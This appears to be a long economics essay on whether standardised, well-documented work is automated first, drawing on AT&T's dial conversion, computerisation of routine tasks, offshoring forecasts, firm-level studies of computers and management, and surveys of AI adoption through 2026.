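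In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) asked why AT&T, which ran most of the American network, took so long to mechanise telephone switching. Almon Strowger invented an automatic switch in 1889, but AT&T didn't open its first dial exchange until 1919. Dial service covered 32 per cent of its telephones by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940, and the company converted its last manual exchange in 1978.

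Only part of those 89 years counts as adoption lag, because the early machines were no better than the operators. AT&T found no real savings in its trials in the early 1900s, and automatic switching did not match operators on speed and errors until the late 1910s. In 1917 the company's engineers began recommending it for large cities, where they expected it to cut the need for operators by 70 to 80 per cent. The last exchange adopted automatic switching about 60 years after the technology had matched operators.

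Feigenbaum and Gross give two reasons. The first is that AT&T had built the rest of its business around operators, who also timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped callers who were lost. Telephone numbers in large cities consisted of an exchange name and four digits, which a caller could say to an operator but couldn't enter on a dial with only ten numerals. AT&T solved this by printing letters next to the numerals, so that callers could dial the start of the exchange's name. It also needed new handsets, new directories, sometimes new buildings, regulators' approval for new prices, and a campaign to teach the public how to dial. Preparing a single exchange usually took two to three years.

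They formalise the problem with a simple model, in which the cost of each activity in the firm is

*g* = 1 − ½*α* × (number of its two tasks automated) − *β* × (1 if both tasks use the same technology, 0 otherwise).

Each activity has two tasks, one specific to it, such as billing, and one common to all activities, call switching. *α* measures the saving from automation and *β* the benefit of having the two tasks fit together. If *α* is 0.2 and *β* is 0.15, the cost is 0.85 with everything manual. Automating only switching raises it to 0.90, because the firm saves 0.10 but loses the 0.15 benefit of fit. Automating everything lowers it to 0.65, but a firm with ten activities then has to pay for eleven conversions instead of one. Such a firm will not automate switching, its most standardised task, until it can afford to automate the rest.

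AT&T had codified a great deal, including numbering plans, directories and billing tickets, but in a form that suited people. Much of this had to change for a dial system, so some of the codification was an obstacle to automation.

The second reason is market size. *Q* subscribers have *Q*(*Q* − 1)/2 possible connections, so Feigenbaum and Gross treat the cost of manual switching, and therefore the saving from automation, as growing with the square of *Q*. If we assume for simplicity that the cost of conversion rises in proportion to the number of subscribers, a city of 10,000 subscribers saves a hundredth as much as a city of 100,000 and spends a tenth as much. If the larger city recovers its money in one year, the smaller one therefore needs ten, even if operators in both follow identical rules.

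The larger a city was, the earlier it tended to adopt dial. By 1940, 98 per cent of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least one dial exchange, compared with 79 per cent of the next 50, 31 per cent of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7 per cent of the rest. Chance also mattered, because managers of AT&T's regional companies made the final decision. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched to dial in 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, did not switch until 1939.

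Size is partly linked to standardisation, though. Operators in small exchanges did a wider range of tasks, while those in large ones specialised, so the places that automated first also had the most finely divided work. I think this is only weak evidence that standardisation mattered, but the regressions can't rule it out. AT&T was also a regulated monopoly, which might have made it slow. Britain and Australia, where the state ran the telephones, took about as long. Both opened their first automatic exchanges in 1912, and the last manual ones closed in 1976 in Britain and 1991 in Australia.

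### What happened to the operators

The automation of telephone operators' work followed the order the thesis predicts. Machines took over local calls, the most uniform part of the job, and left long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies to people. AT&T gave this remaining work to more experienced operators.

A companion paper, *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024), measures the employment effects by comparing American cities of up to 100,000 people before and after conversion, using census records from 1910 to 1940. Of 2,845 such cities, 261 had converted by 1940. The number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent immediately after conversion. This was a large shock, since about 4 per cent of young, white, American-born working women were operators in 1920.

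Most of the women who lost these jobs had changed their surnames on marriage, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that amateur genealogists had posted online to find them in the next census. They compared each operator with working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhood. Ten years later, operators in converted cities were 8 percentage points, or about a third, less likely to still be operators than those elsewhere. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Among the women still working, the share in a lower-paid occupation than before was about 10 points higher.

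Younger women who had not yet started work did better. Conversion had no detectable effect on their employment rate overall, though the rate did fall in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest. Operators' share of young working women's jobs fell by 1.5 percentage points, but secretarial work gained 0.5 points and restaurant work 0.8. These gains offset most of the loss, although some of the new jobs paid less.

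The finding of no overall effect is uncertain. The estimated change in young women's employment rate is 0.03 points with a standard error of 0.43, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.8 to +0.9. The operator jobs lost came to 0.66 points on the same scale. A fall of that size is just inside the interval, so it is possible that none of those jobs was replaced. The study also found no clear fall in wages, but it couldn't rule out a change of 10 per cent in either direction.

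### Computers and routine work, 1960 to 1998

One company can't show whether standardisation predicts automation in general. The 2003 study by Autor and colleagues, which defined routine work, comes closer because it covers 140 American industries. It combined census and survey data on who worked where with job descriptions from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles. For the Dictionary, government examiners observed workplaces and rated more than 12,000 occupations on 44 characteristics.

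The measure of routine information work was how far a job required people to adapt to set limits, tolerances or standards. That is unusually close to process standardisation, although it describes an occupation and not any firm's procedures. Finger dexterity stood for routine manual work, which is a much weaker proxy: a surgeon needs it too. For each industry, the study calculated the share of routine tasks in all tasks in 1960, before computers were common, and used it to predict where the industry would rank in computer use in 1997:

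computer use (percentile) = −24.56 + 1.85 × routine share in 1960.

An industry with a routine share 10 points higher ranked about 19 percentiles higher in computer use, equivalent to roughly 13 percentage points more of its workers using a computer. The estimate is 1.85 percentiles per point of routine share, with a standard error of 0.48, so the relationship is unlikely to be chance. But the routine share explains only 10 per cent of the variation between industries, and a 10-point difference is large, equal to two standard deviations. Industries' routine shares in 1960 would have predicted the order of computerisation somewhat better than a random guess.

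Work then shifted from routine to non-routine tasks, as expected. On a scale where the average job of 1960 scores 50, routine information work fell by 8.7 points between 1970 and 1998 and routine manual work by 4.3, while analytical work rose by 6.8 and work that involved managing and dealing with people by 11.5. Industries that took up computers faster shifted more. The same industries showed no such pattern in the 1960s, which makes it less likely that they would have shifted without computers. But when Autor and colleagues replaced their measure of routine information work with a broader composite, the link with computerisation was statistically significant only in the 1990s.

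In the study's model, every industry faces the same falling price of computing. An industry's routine share determines how strongly it responds, but the pace depends on how quickly the price falls. A forecaster who knew the routine shares would therefore still have needed to predict the price of computers.

### One bank, two floors

Comparing industries leaves out what managers do. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002), in *Upstairs, Downstairs*, studied two departments of a large American bank after it introduced image processing, which let staff work from digital pictures of cheques instead of the paper originals. The Boston Fed's shorter account, also titled *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), calls the bank Cabot Bank and puts its volume at 2.8 million cheques a day.

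In the downstairs department, which processed deposits, computers replaced workers with a high-school education in the core tasks, and the remaining jobs became more specialised. The upstairs department handled exceptions, which were cheques that somebody had to look into, for instance because the account was overdrawn. There, the bank combined tasks it had previously kept separate, and its demand for particular skills rose, especially problem-solving and seeing how the whole process fitted together.

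Much as in the previous section's comparison of claims triage and account planning, the technology and management were the same but the tasks differed. The more standardised floor lost work to the machine, as the thesis predicts. But Autor and colleagues stress that technological and organisational change depended on each other, and the bank's managers could have divided the upstairs work more finely instead of combining it. With only two departments, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the tasks and how much from that decision. Autor and colleagues also found that regulation could affect the short-term consequences. American banks at the time generally had to present the paper cheque to the bank that would pay it, unless that bank agreed otherwise, so some paper handling had to continue however good the images were.

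### Offshoring as a parallel test

Moving service work abroad resembles automating it. When a firm sends its bookkeeping to another country, the people doing it can't ask the firm's staff questions in person, so written rules and digital records should help. In the 2000s many economists expected a great deal of office work to move abroad.

The best-known forecast, Blinder's *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (2007), ranked more than 800 occupations by how easily firms could move the work abroad. Blinder judged that 22 to 29 per cent of American jobs, or 29 to 38 million out of about 130 million, were potentially offshorable or would become so within a decade or two. He did not estimate how many would actually leave, although people often read the figures that way. The published version, Blinder (2009), also found almost no correlation between a job's offshorability and the education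 it required, so the offshorable jobs were not only low-skilled office jobs.

Adam Ozimek, then an economist at the freelancing platform Upwork, checked the forecast in 2019. *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019), a Marginal Revolution blog post quoting a newspaper report, gives the results. Ozimek had data for 26 occupations that Blinder had called highly offshorable. Over the decade, 15 had grown and 11 had shrunk, and the 26 together had lost fewer than 200,000 jobs. Ozimek's own report for the Economic Innovation Group, *Overboard on Offshore Fears* (2023), found no link between an occupation's predicted risk and later job losses. It did find a growing link with remote work, because firms had used the technology to hire people who worked from home in the United States. That conclusion suited Upwork, which sells access to remote workers, but the job counts don't depend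 on it.

The evidence that codifiable jobs moved abroad is thin. Data entry, which is among the most standardised office work, shrank, while the number of actuaries, whose work takes more judgement, grew. But data entry would have shrunk anyway as customers typed in their own details online. Net job counts also can't show where work went, because an occupation can lose jobs to other countries and still grow at home. Survey data on individual workers from 1996 to 2006 show small harm from offshoring services to China and India, and larger gains from selling services to those countries.

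Blinder's ranking is a poor test of codification because it was based on what a job involved and where somebody had to do it, regardless of whether firms had written the work down. That makes it more like an AI exposure score, and its record is a reason to be cautious about those scores. It may have been right about what work firms could move and still have been a bad guide to what they would move within ten years.

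### Order and timing

The cases mostly support the thesis that machines take over standardised work first. In table-making, telephone operation and cheque processing, machines took over the more standardised parts first, and across industries the share of routine work weakly predicts computer use. The cases are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because historians and economists study jobs that machines did take over. Garment sewing has followed fixed steps for more than a century, but people still do most of it. Limp cloth is hard for machines to handle, and this has mattered more than how standardised the sewing is.

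Older machines needed explicit rules, so standardising a task was part of making it technically possible to automate, and the two hypotheses made almost the same prediction. For language models, the historical order might hold only to the extent that written procedures make AI cheaper or safer to use, which is a smaller role than they had before.

Standardisation is a poor guide to when tasks were automated. It can't explain why one telephone exchange converted in 1919 and another in 1978. Volume, cost and the number of other activities that depended on the task explain much more. Feigenbaum and Gross give the example of the US tax authority, which began automating the processing of returns in the 1960s because manual methods could not keep up with the volume. It had to introduce a new taxpayer identification system and move work from local branches to central offices. By contrast, washing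 machines replaced hand laundering with few other changes, because little else depended on how people washed clothes.

A ranking of occupations by standardisation in 1890 would probably have put telephone operators near the top, and machines did prove able to replace most of them. Predicting when this would happen would have been much harder. In 1940, when 60 per cent of AT&T's telephones were already on dial, hearings in Congress raised the prospect of a completely mechanised service "in a few years", but it took another 38 years.

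## Why did the same computers change some firms and countries and not others?

AT&T's exchanges all belonged to one company, so they offer little evidence of how different organisations use the same machine. Computers allow a wider comparison. By the 1990s, firms in rich countries could buy much the same computers at similar prices, yet their results differed a great deal. According to *Americans Do IT Better* (Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen, 2012), output per hour in the United States grew by 1.3 per cent a year from 1980 to 1995 and by 2.2 per cent from 1995 to 2006, while growth in Europe slowed from 2.3 to 1.4 per cent. Productivity growth rose about as much among European makers of computers and chips as among American ones, but Europe fell behind in industries that use computers heavily, such as retail and wholesale.

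Most of the firm-level evidence links the largest gains from computers to a particular way of managing people. If codification decides what a machine can do for a firm, the largest gains should instead have gone to firms with the most standard procedures and the fullest records.

### Computers and reorganisation

In *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002) found that buying computers, reorganising work, and offering new products and services were each worth more to large American firms that also made the other two changes. Firms making these changes tended to employ more skilled people. Computers also affected the demand for labour more strongly in firms that had reorganised.

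Economists call such changes complements. Bloom and colleagues use a formula with the same form as the exposure-adoption gradient, but with the firm's organisation in place of codification. Simplified, it is

effect of computers = *α* + *σ* × *O*

The effect is the percentage rise in output per worker that comes with 1 per cent more computer capital per worker, and *O* measures how the firm organises and manages its work. If *σ* is above zero, firms with a higher *O* get more from the same computers.

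Researchers can look for *σ* by checking whether computers go with higher productivity in firms with a high *O*, or whether those firms buy more computers. The productivity test would fail if every firm bought exactly the number of computers that suited its organisation, because firms with the same *O* would own the same number and there would be nothing to compare. If firms ended up with computers by accident, the productivity test would work but the purchasing test would find nothing. Bresnahan and colleagues found complementarity with both tests, which is more convincing than either result alone.

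Their measure of organisation fits poorly with the codification thesis. It combined six survey questions: three about teamwork, two about whether workers set their own pace and methods, and one about employee involvement. A firm scores highly by letting workers choose how to do their jobs, which is close to the opposite of process standardisation.

In *The Extroverted Firm*, Tambe, Hitt and Brynjolfsson (2011) used data on 253 firms to test whether computers help more in firms that are good at noticing outside changes, such as what customers and competitors are doing. They expected the benefit to be larger still if those firms also let staff make more decisions. The firms that combined computers with both practices were more productive. A firm could plausibly need good records to notice such changes, but the staff who respond to them need some freedom to depart from the manual.

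These comparisons can't show what would have happened if a particular firm had reorganised. Good managers might buy computers, delegate decisions and run a productive firm without any of these causing the others.

### What American owners did with British computers

Bloom and colleagues came closer to an experiment by studying American-owned businesses in Britain. If the American advantage came from conditions in America, such as its large market or light regulation, these businesses should not have had it. They used British government data on shops, factories and offices from 1995 to 2003, with 21,746 observations. About 8 per cent of the establishments had American owners, 31 per cent belonged to other multinationals and the rest were purely British.

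In industries that use computers heavily, 10 per cent more computer capital came with about 0.5 per cent more output per worker at American-owned establishments and about 0.1 per cent more at others. These figures come from changes within the same establishment over time, so a permanent advantage such as a good location can't explain them. The size of the parent company didn't account for the gap either. In other industries, American ownership made no detectable difference.

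Bloom and colleagues looked at British establishments that changed hands, to test whether American firms had simply bought ones that were already good with computers. Before the takeover, establishments that American firms later bought got no more out of computers than those that other firms later bought. Afterwards they got more, but only from the second year. The first-year difference was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero, which fits the idea that new owners need time to reorganise.

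The takeover result is weaker than the result for the whole sample. It has only 261 observations from before a takeover and 1,006 from after, and the change between the two periods is significant only at the 10 per cent level. But it does rule out the simplest version of the explanation that Americans were just good at choosing what to buy.

### Was it management or codification?

The British data don't cover how the owners managed, so Bloom and colleagues matched 720 firms in seven European countries to a telephone survey of management practices, covering 1999 to 2006. The interviewers asked open questions, such as how the firm promotes people, and scored the answers without telling the managers. Four of the 18 questions concerned people management, meaning how the firm hires, rewards and promotes staff and deals with poor performers.

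American firms scored highest on these four. At a firm with an average score, 10 per cent more computers per worker came with about 1.4 per cent more sales per worker, compared with about 2.8 per cent at a firm one standard deviation above average. Once Bloom and colleagues took this into account, the extra return that American firms got from computers fell by more than half, from 0.179 to 0.078, and was no longer statistically significant.

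They conclude that people management explains most of the American advantage. The direction is probably right, but how much it explains is uncertain. The estimate of 0.078 has a standard error of 0.072, so its 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.22 and includes the original 0.179. The evidence is much firmer that computers and people management go together, whoever owns the firm.

The survey also covered shop-floor operations, targets and monitoring, which are nearer to codification than promotions are, since a firm that monitors its performance closely has to keep records of it. All of these practices went with higher returns to computers, but the relationships were weaker than the one for people management and not statistically significant. Bloom and colleagues also checked what kind of software each firm ran, including the large packages that handle orders, stock and accounts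 in one system. American and European firms ran different kinds of software, but controlling for this did not change the results. On this evidence, neither the type of software nor the closeness of monitoring explains why some firms got more from computers.

None of this tests codification directly, because the survey doesn't measure how much of a firm's work follows written rules or how complete its records are. Its sample of 720 firms is also small for separating the effects of different management practices. Bloom and colleagues chose the four people-management questions partly because computers seem to work best where employees can make decisions and experiment. But a firm can reward its best salespeople generously and still tell them exactly what to say, so a high score isn't proof of looser control.

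### Why might looser control have helped?

One explanation is that nobody knows at first how to use a new technology well. Bloom and colleagues cite a theory by Daron Acemoglu and others in which delegation becomes more attractive under such uncertainty, because the people closest to the work may know things that managers at head office don't. Strictly enforcing a procedure written before the computer arrived would stop staff from finding a better way to work.

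If so, the advantage of looser control might fade once a firm has worked out what to do. Mahr and Kretschmer (2010) argue that computers can also work well with centralised decisions, depending on the kind of learning a firm pursues. A firm that wants to improve a process it already understands plausibly gains from finding the best version and imposing it everywhere, while a firm still looking for a new process would lose by doing so.

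In the 1980s, computers gave staff in American bank branches more varied jobs but also put them under closer electronic supervision, according to a case study by Hunter and others that Bloom and colleagues describe. Cash machines took over tellers' standardised work, so banks needed fewer tellers. The remaining staff could use personal computers to sell mortgages and insurance directly to customers, which had been the manager's job. Regional managers could also watch the branches from a distance, and the banks removed much of the management layer in between.

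This suggests a way to reconcile the firm studies with the thesis. A computer might take over the standardised part of a job and leave people with the exceptions, which they handle better with some discretion. The firm would then look decentralised because it had automated its codified work. The cheque-processing bank described earlier had a similar pattern, with more specialised jobs on one floor and broader ones on the other. Data on whole firms can't confirm this explanation because they don't record which tasks the computers took over.

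The studies by Bresnahan, Bloom and their colleagues measure how much a firm gained from computers, whereas the codification thesis is about which work machines take over first. Firm A could automate its invoices early because of its written rule and still gain less overall than a competitor that used computers to change how it sells. The evidence therefore counts most heavily against a broader claim that people often attach to the thesis, that the best-documented firms will gain the most.

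### Digital records in hospitals

Electronic medical records replace paper charts with digital data on a patient's history, tests and treatment, so hospitals that adopt them should be a good place to look for savings from large-scale digitisation. In *The Trillion Dollar Conundrum* (2014), Dranove, Greenstein and colleagues followed thousands of American hospitals from 1996 to 2009 and found that, on average, costs rose slightly after adoption.

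Hospitals' costs rose at first nearly everywhere. They fell after three years in places where local firms already used information technology intensively, but were still higher after six years elsewhere. The hospitals were buying the same kind of technology, but those in the first group could more easily find people who knew how to install it, adapt it and train others to use it.

Better records therefore saved money within six years only where the skills to exploit them were available nearby. Those skills were in the local labour market, not in the hospital's own procedures, so a survey of how well each hospital had documented its work might not have captured the main difference.

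This finding needs some caution because places that use a lot of information technology tend to be big cities, where hospitals also differ in size, wages and management. Costs are also an imperfect measure, since a hospital might spend more because it treats patients better or bills for more of what it does. The software of the time could do little with a doctor's typed notes, which language models can now read, so the finding may be better evidence of how long hospitals took to benefit from that software than of how valuable records are to an AI system.

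### The productivity J-curve

The rise and fall in hospital costs resembles a more general pattern. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that a major new technology requires a lot of investment that national statistics don't count, such as redesigning processes and training people. Economists call the results intangible assets. While firms are building these assets, measured productivity growth is too low, because the statistics count the staff's time as an input but don't count the assets as output. Later it is too high, because the statistics count the goods the assets help produce but still don't count the assets as inputs.

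A small example with invented numbers shows both errors. A firm has 100 people, each of whom normally produces one unit a year. In years 2 and 3, ten of them stop serving customers and redesign the work around new software, which we assume is free. The new process took 20 person-years to build, so it is then worth 20 units. From year 4 it yields 6 extra units a year. A fifth of it goes out of date annually, and four people work on replacing that part.

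| Year | People serving customers | People redesigning or maintaining | Extra output from the new process | Output the statistics count | Output including the work on the process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| 4 | 96 | 4 | 6 | 102 | 106 |
| 5 | 96 | 4 | 6 | 102 | 106 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 per cent in year 2 and jumps by 13 per cent in year 4, although the firm's efficiency never changes. In years 2 and 3 it produces as much as before, but part of the output is a new process. From year 4 it produces 6 per cent more because it has more capital, which earns an ordinary return. Of the 6 extra units, 4 pay for upkeep and the other 2 are a 10 per cent return on the capital's value. Any real gain in efficiency would come on top of this. By year 5 measured growth is correct again, even though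 four people are still doing work that the statistics omit.

Writing rules and cleaning up records is an investment of this kind. If Firm A could reuse half of its existing documentation, its redesign might take 10 person-years instead of 20, and its dip would be half as deep. Earlier codification therefore shortens the wait if it fits the new system. AT&T's directories and exchange names mostly didn't fit. But training and reorganisation produce the same J-curve, so observing one doesn't show that codification was the missing investment.

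Since nobody records intangible assets directly, Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer them from share prices. If a firm spends $1 million on computers and investors then value it at $3 million more, they attribute most of the other $2 million to the training, new processes and similar assets that accompanied the computers. They estimate that the level of US productivity was 11.3 per cent above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above it at the end of 2017. The effect was larger for software than for hardware, and still small for AI. Share prices also reflect market power and investors' enthusiasm, so some of the value attributed to better processes may come from these instead.

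People can also use the theory to excuse bad investments, because these look the same as good ones that haven't paid off yet. Hospitals outside the technology-intensive areas had gone six years without savings, and at some point it makes sense to conclude that the savings aren't coming. It's hard to say when, since electrification took about a generation to pay off because factories had to change their layouts.

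### Japan's technical books

Bloom and colleagues suggest that American firms manage people differently partly because they face more competition, have more graduates to hire and operate under looser employment rules. Countries might also differ in how much useful knowledge is written down in a language their people can read. Nineteenth-century Japan is the closest historical test of codification itself.

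Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2024), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, start from the fact that books on industrial technology existed in only a few languages. An English or French manufacturer could read about a new process, while a Japanese one in 1860 mostly could not. After the Meiji Restoration of 1868, the Japanese government sponsored technical translation on a huge scale. This required inventing words, because Japanese had none for much of the new machinery. It was a literal case of Cowan and Foray's second step in codification, creating a language for the activity.

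Juhász and colleagues identified the industries that stood to gain most from the technology in British patents. Using trade data, they found that these industries became relatively more productive only in countries and colonies with access to written technical knowledge. In Japan, this happened only once the country had as much of this knowledge in Japanese as Germany had in German in 1870.

This is almost the regression proposed earlier for AI, with countries in place of firms. Relevance to British patents measures exposure, and technical books measure codification. The two interact, with the industries that had most to gain from the technology pulling ahead only where people could read how to use it, so exposure alone does not explain the result.

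Meiji Japan also built schools and railways, imported machinery and hired foreign engineers. Most of these would have helped industry in general, but the engineers presumably went to the industries where British technology was most useful, so they could account for part of the result. Comparing Japan with other countries helps address this, though few of them changed as much or as quickly.

The bigger limitation for AI is that the translated books did not describe how any particular Japanese mill did its work. Juhász and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that public texts help a technology spread, but much weaker evidence that a firm's own manuals do. Firm A and Firm B can both get the public texts through a language model, so those texts can't explain a gap between the two.

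### Do earlier technologies speed up later ones?

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lags varied widely between countries and were shorter for newer technologies. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person.

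These lags are measured from the date of invention, so they include the time a technology takes to become good enough to use, as do the 89 years between Strowger's switch and AT&T's last manual exchange.

*Cross-Country Technology Adoption* (2004), an earlier paper by the same economists, examined the spread of more than 20 technologies across 23 rich countries between 1788 and 2001. The main reasons for differences in adoption were a country's education, its type of government, its openness to trade, and how far it had adopted the technology's predecessor. The last of these is the nearest national equivalent to the idea that firms with more software will adopt AI sooner. But a telegraph network could prepare a country for telephones by leaving behind poles, trained engineers, customers used to paying for messages, and written procedures. The study can't isolate the contribution of the procedures,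 and education has a separate effect.

A predecessor can also slow adoption, as operators did at AT&T. Countries with few landlines took up mobile phones quickly, partly because they had no good alternative. The positive average effect means only that preparation usually outweighed such obstacles in these 23 countries.

When a country first uses a technology is also a poor guide to how much it eventually uses it. Comin and Mestieri (2018) found in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* that, over two centuries, poor countries narrowed the gap with rich ones in how quickly they adopted new technologies but fell further behind in how intensively they used them.

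### Routine work where computers were scarce

If computers removed routine work in rich countries, it should have lasted longer where there were fewer computers. Testing this requires knowing what people do at work in each country, but for a long time researchers applied American job descriptions to everyone. Lewandowski, Park and Schotte (2020), in *The Global Distribution of Routine and Non-Routine Work*, instead used surveys of workers in more than forty countries. They found that people in poorer countries did more routine work than people with the same occupation in richer ones. Poorer countries had also shifted away from routine work much more slowly.

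In related work, Lewandowski, Park and others attribute more of the difference between countries to computer use than to trade, education or the mix of industries. That fits the idea that computers were the cause, but causation could also run the other way, because an employer has less reason to buy a computer for a low-wage worker whose job consists of simple repeated steps. Rich countries also moved some of their routine work to poorer ones, so the slower decline of routine work in poorer countries is partly due to the jobs they gained, not only to their having fewer machines.

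A large stock of routine work did not by itself lead to computer adoption. In the payback formula, low wages reduce the yearly saving, so a task can be well suited to a machine and still not be worth automating. Much of this routine work was probably also undocumented, so we can't tell from the surveys whether low wages or missing records limited adoption.

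## Do firms with more software and digital records adopt AI first?

Surveys of firms can do more than surveys of workers to show whether missing records hold back automation, because researchers can ask the same firm about its software, data and use of AI. They nearly always find that firms with more software and data are more likely to use AI, but it is much less clear whether the software and data are the reason.

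### The technology ladder before ChatGPT

Zolas and colleagues (2020) analysed a 2018 US Census Bureau survey of more than 850,000 American firms. Digital record-keeping was widespread, some use of cloud computing (software and computing power rented over the internet) was common, and AI use was rare. Most firms that used AI also had digital records and cloud services. Zolas and colleagues interpreted this pattern as a hierarchy in which firms digitise their records, move to the cloud, and only then adopt AI.

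A single survey can't show the order in which firms adopted these technologies, and the pattern would look similar even if adopting one didn't lead to adopting another. Suppose 700 of 1,000 firms use the cloud, 50 use AI, and the two are unrelated. About 35 of the 50 AI users will still use the cloud, because most firms do. A better test is whether AI is more common among cloud users than among other firms. In this example it isn't, since 5 per cent of each group uses AI.

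Acemoglu and colleagues (2022), using American data, and Calvino and Fontanelli (2023), using data from 11 countries, also found that firms using AI were larger and already more digitalised than other firms. Calvino and Fontanelli found that the higher productivity of AI users often came from their skills and other intangible assets, not from AI itself.

This evidence dates from before ChatGPT, when using AI often meant training a model on a firm's own data, so records were nearly a technical requirement. Language models are already trained when firms start using them, so the link may be weaker now.

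### Fifteen countries, one method

Calvino, Costa and Haerle (2026) extended this work to 15 countries for the OECD in *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*. National experts ran the same computer code on official surveys from 2017 to 2023, which mostly cover firms with at least ten workers. The data include little use of generative AI.

For each country, Calvino and colleagues drew a network of technologies, with a stronger link between two technologies the more firms used both. Fast broadband, cloud services and two kinds of business software were near the centre. Customer relationship management (CRM) software logs a firm's dealings with its customers. Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, the closest match to Firm A's accounting package, runs orders, stock and accounts in one system. They concluded that more advanced technologies, including AI, tend to build on these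 four. But the network has the same weakness as the ladder, since a technology that most firms use will be near the centre whether or not it helps them adopt others.

Their regressions avoid this problem. For each country, they predict whether a firm uses AI from its size, age, industry and *digital intensity*, which is the share of the other technologies in the survey that the firm uses. The survey covers up to eight of these: big data analysis, cloud services, internet-connected devices, robots, 3D printing, CRM, ERP and e-commerce. Digital intensity predicted AI use in all ten countries that had the necessary data. The coefficients ranged from 0.13 in Estonia to 0.90 in Denmark. In the Netherlands the coefficient was 0.75, so a firm that used one more of the eight technologies was about 9 percentage points more likely to use AI.

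Digital intensity modestly improves predictions of which firms use AI. In Belgium, size, age and industry explain 14 per cent of the variation in AI use between firms, and adding digital intensity raises this to 21 per cent. The same addition raises the share from 10 to 15 per cent in France and from 4 to 6.5 per cent in Italy. Regressions with a yes-or-no outcome rarely explain much of the variation, but a forecaster who knew a firm's size, age, industry and digital intensity would still often be wrong about whether it used AI.

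Digital intensity is also a rough measure of codification. A factory with robots and a 3D printer scores as high as a law firm with cloud storage and a client database. The surveys record what a firm uses now, not when it started using it, so they show which technologies firms use together but not which came first. A firm that rented cloud services to run AI would raise the coefficient, even though its interest in AI came first.

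AI users had higher sales per worker than similar firms in 10 of 14 countries, by between 7.7 per cent in France and 31 per cent in Belgium. When Calvino and colleagues controlled for digital intensity, and for skills where they had the data, this productivity advantage remained statistically significant in only two of the ten countries, and was much smaller in both. Most of the advantage was therefore associated with being digitalised rather than with using AI. This fits the idea that well-documented firms had already made many of the possible savings with older software.

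Another possible reason is that the gains take time. McElheran and colleagues (2025) found causal evidence that industrial AI and robots followed the J-curve, so a survey soon after adoption would miss the gains. In Denmark, value added per worker grew 3.7 per cent more over two years at early AI users than at other firms, according to work by Frederic Warzynski that Calvino and colleagues describe.

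### How many American firms use AI?

The Census Bureau asks a sample of American businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the previous fortnight. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tabulates the answers. The share of businesses with employees that said yes rose from 17.3 per cent in the first half of November 2025 to 25.0 per cent in the survey covering 19 October to 1 November 2026.

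The Census Bureau changed its AI question twice, and only the first change made a large difference to the reported rate of AI use. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, reports that the rate on that measure rose from 4.6 per cent at the start of 2024 to 10 per cent in September 2025. The Bureau then widened the question to any business function, and the rate jumped. Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that an executive order led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in October 2026. The rate was 24.6 per cent just before this change and 24.2 per cent just after, so the new name doesn't seem to have confused many respondents.

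Other sources give much higher figures. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 per cent of their firms used AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product or service by September 2026. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the Census figure of about 18 per cent of firms at the end of 2025 with a survey in which about 41 per cent of individuals used generative AI for work. These figures measure different things in different samples, and the choice of survey can change the adoption rate by more than any plausible effect of codification, so only comparisons within one survey are useful here.

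In the Census survey, large firms use AI most. Willison's chart, which averages six surveys up to early October 2026, shows AI in use at 40.7 per cent of businesses with 250 or more employees and 33.5 per cent of those with 100 to 249. This fits the codification thesis, but firm size could produce the same pattern even if documentation had no effect. Firms with one to four employees used AI slightly more (23.3 per cent) than firms with five to nine (21.1 per cent), although a business of three people seldom has a manual or an ERP system. Its owner can open a chatbot without either, but that is first use of AI, not the handover of work to it.

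Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, separate these two kinds of adoption better than most. They added questions to the Census survey between November 2025 and January 2026. Eighteen per cent of firms used AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or IT, and 57 per cent of those used it in three functions or fewer. Workers used AI for their own tasks in 23 per cent of firms. So in at least 5 per cent of firms, workers used AI although the firm reported none in any business function. Bonney and colleagues also found firms that used AI in a function but reported no use by workers. A single yes-or-no question combines both kinds of adoption, although codification should matter less for a worker using a chatbot than for a firm using AI in a business function.

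Adopters most often used AI in sales and marketing (52 per cent), followed by strategy (45 per cent) and IT (41 per cent). Strategy is surely among a firm's least codified activities. Adopters seem to use AI where it can help someone think or write at least as often as where procedures are clearest.

### Software and ChatGPT Enterprise

Data from company accounts are less vague than surveys. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studies ChatGPT Enterprise, a version of ChatGPT that companies pay for and administer centrally. The amount of text it generated grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and roughly fourfold among companies that already had it in June 2025. If the June total is 1, those companies added about 3 and newcomers added about 3, so about half the growth came from firms that had already adopted. When a firm adopts AI is therefore a poor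 guide to how much it will use it.

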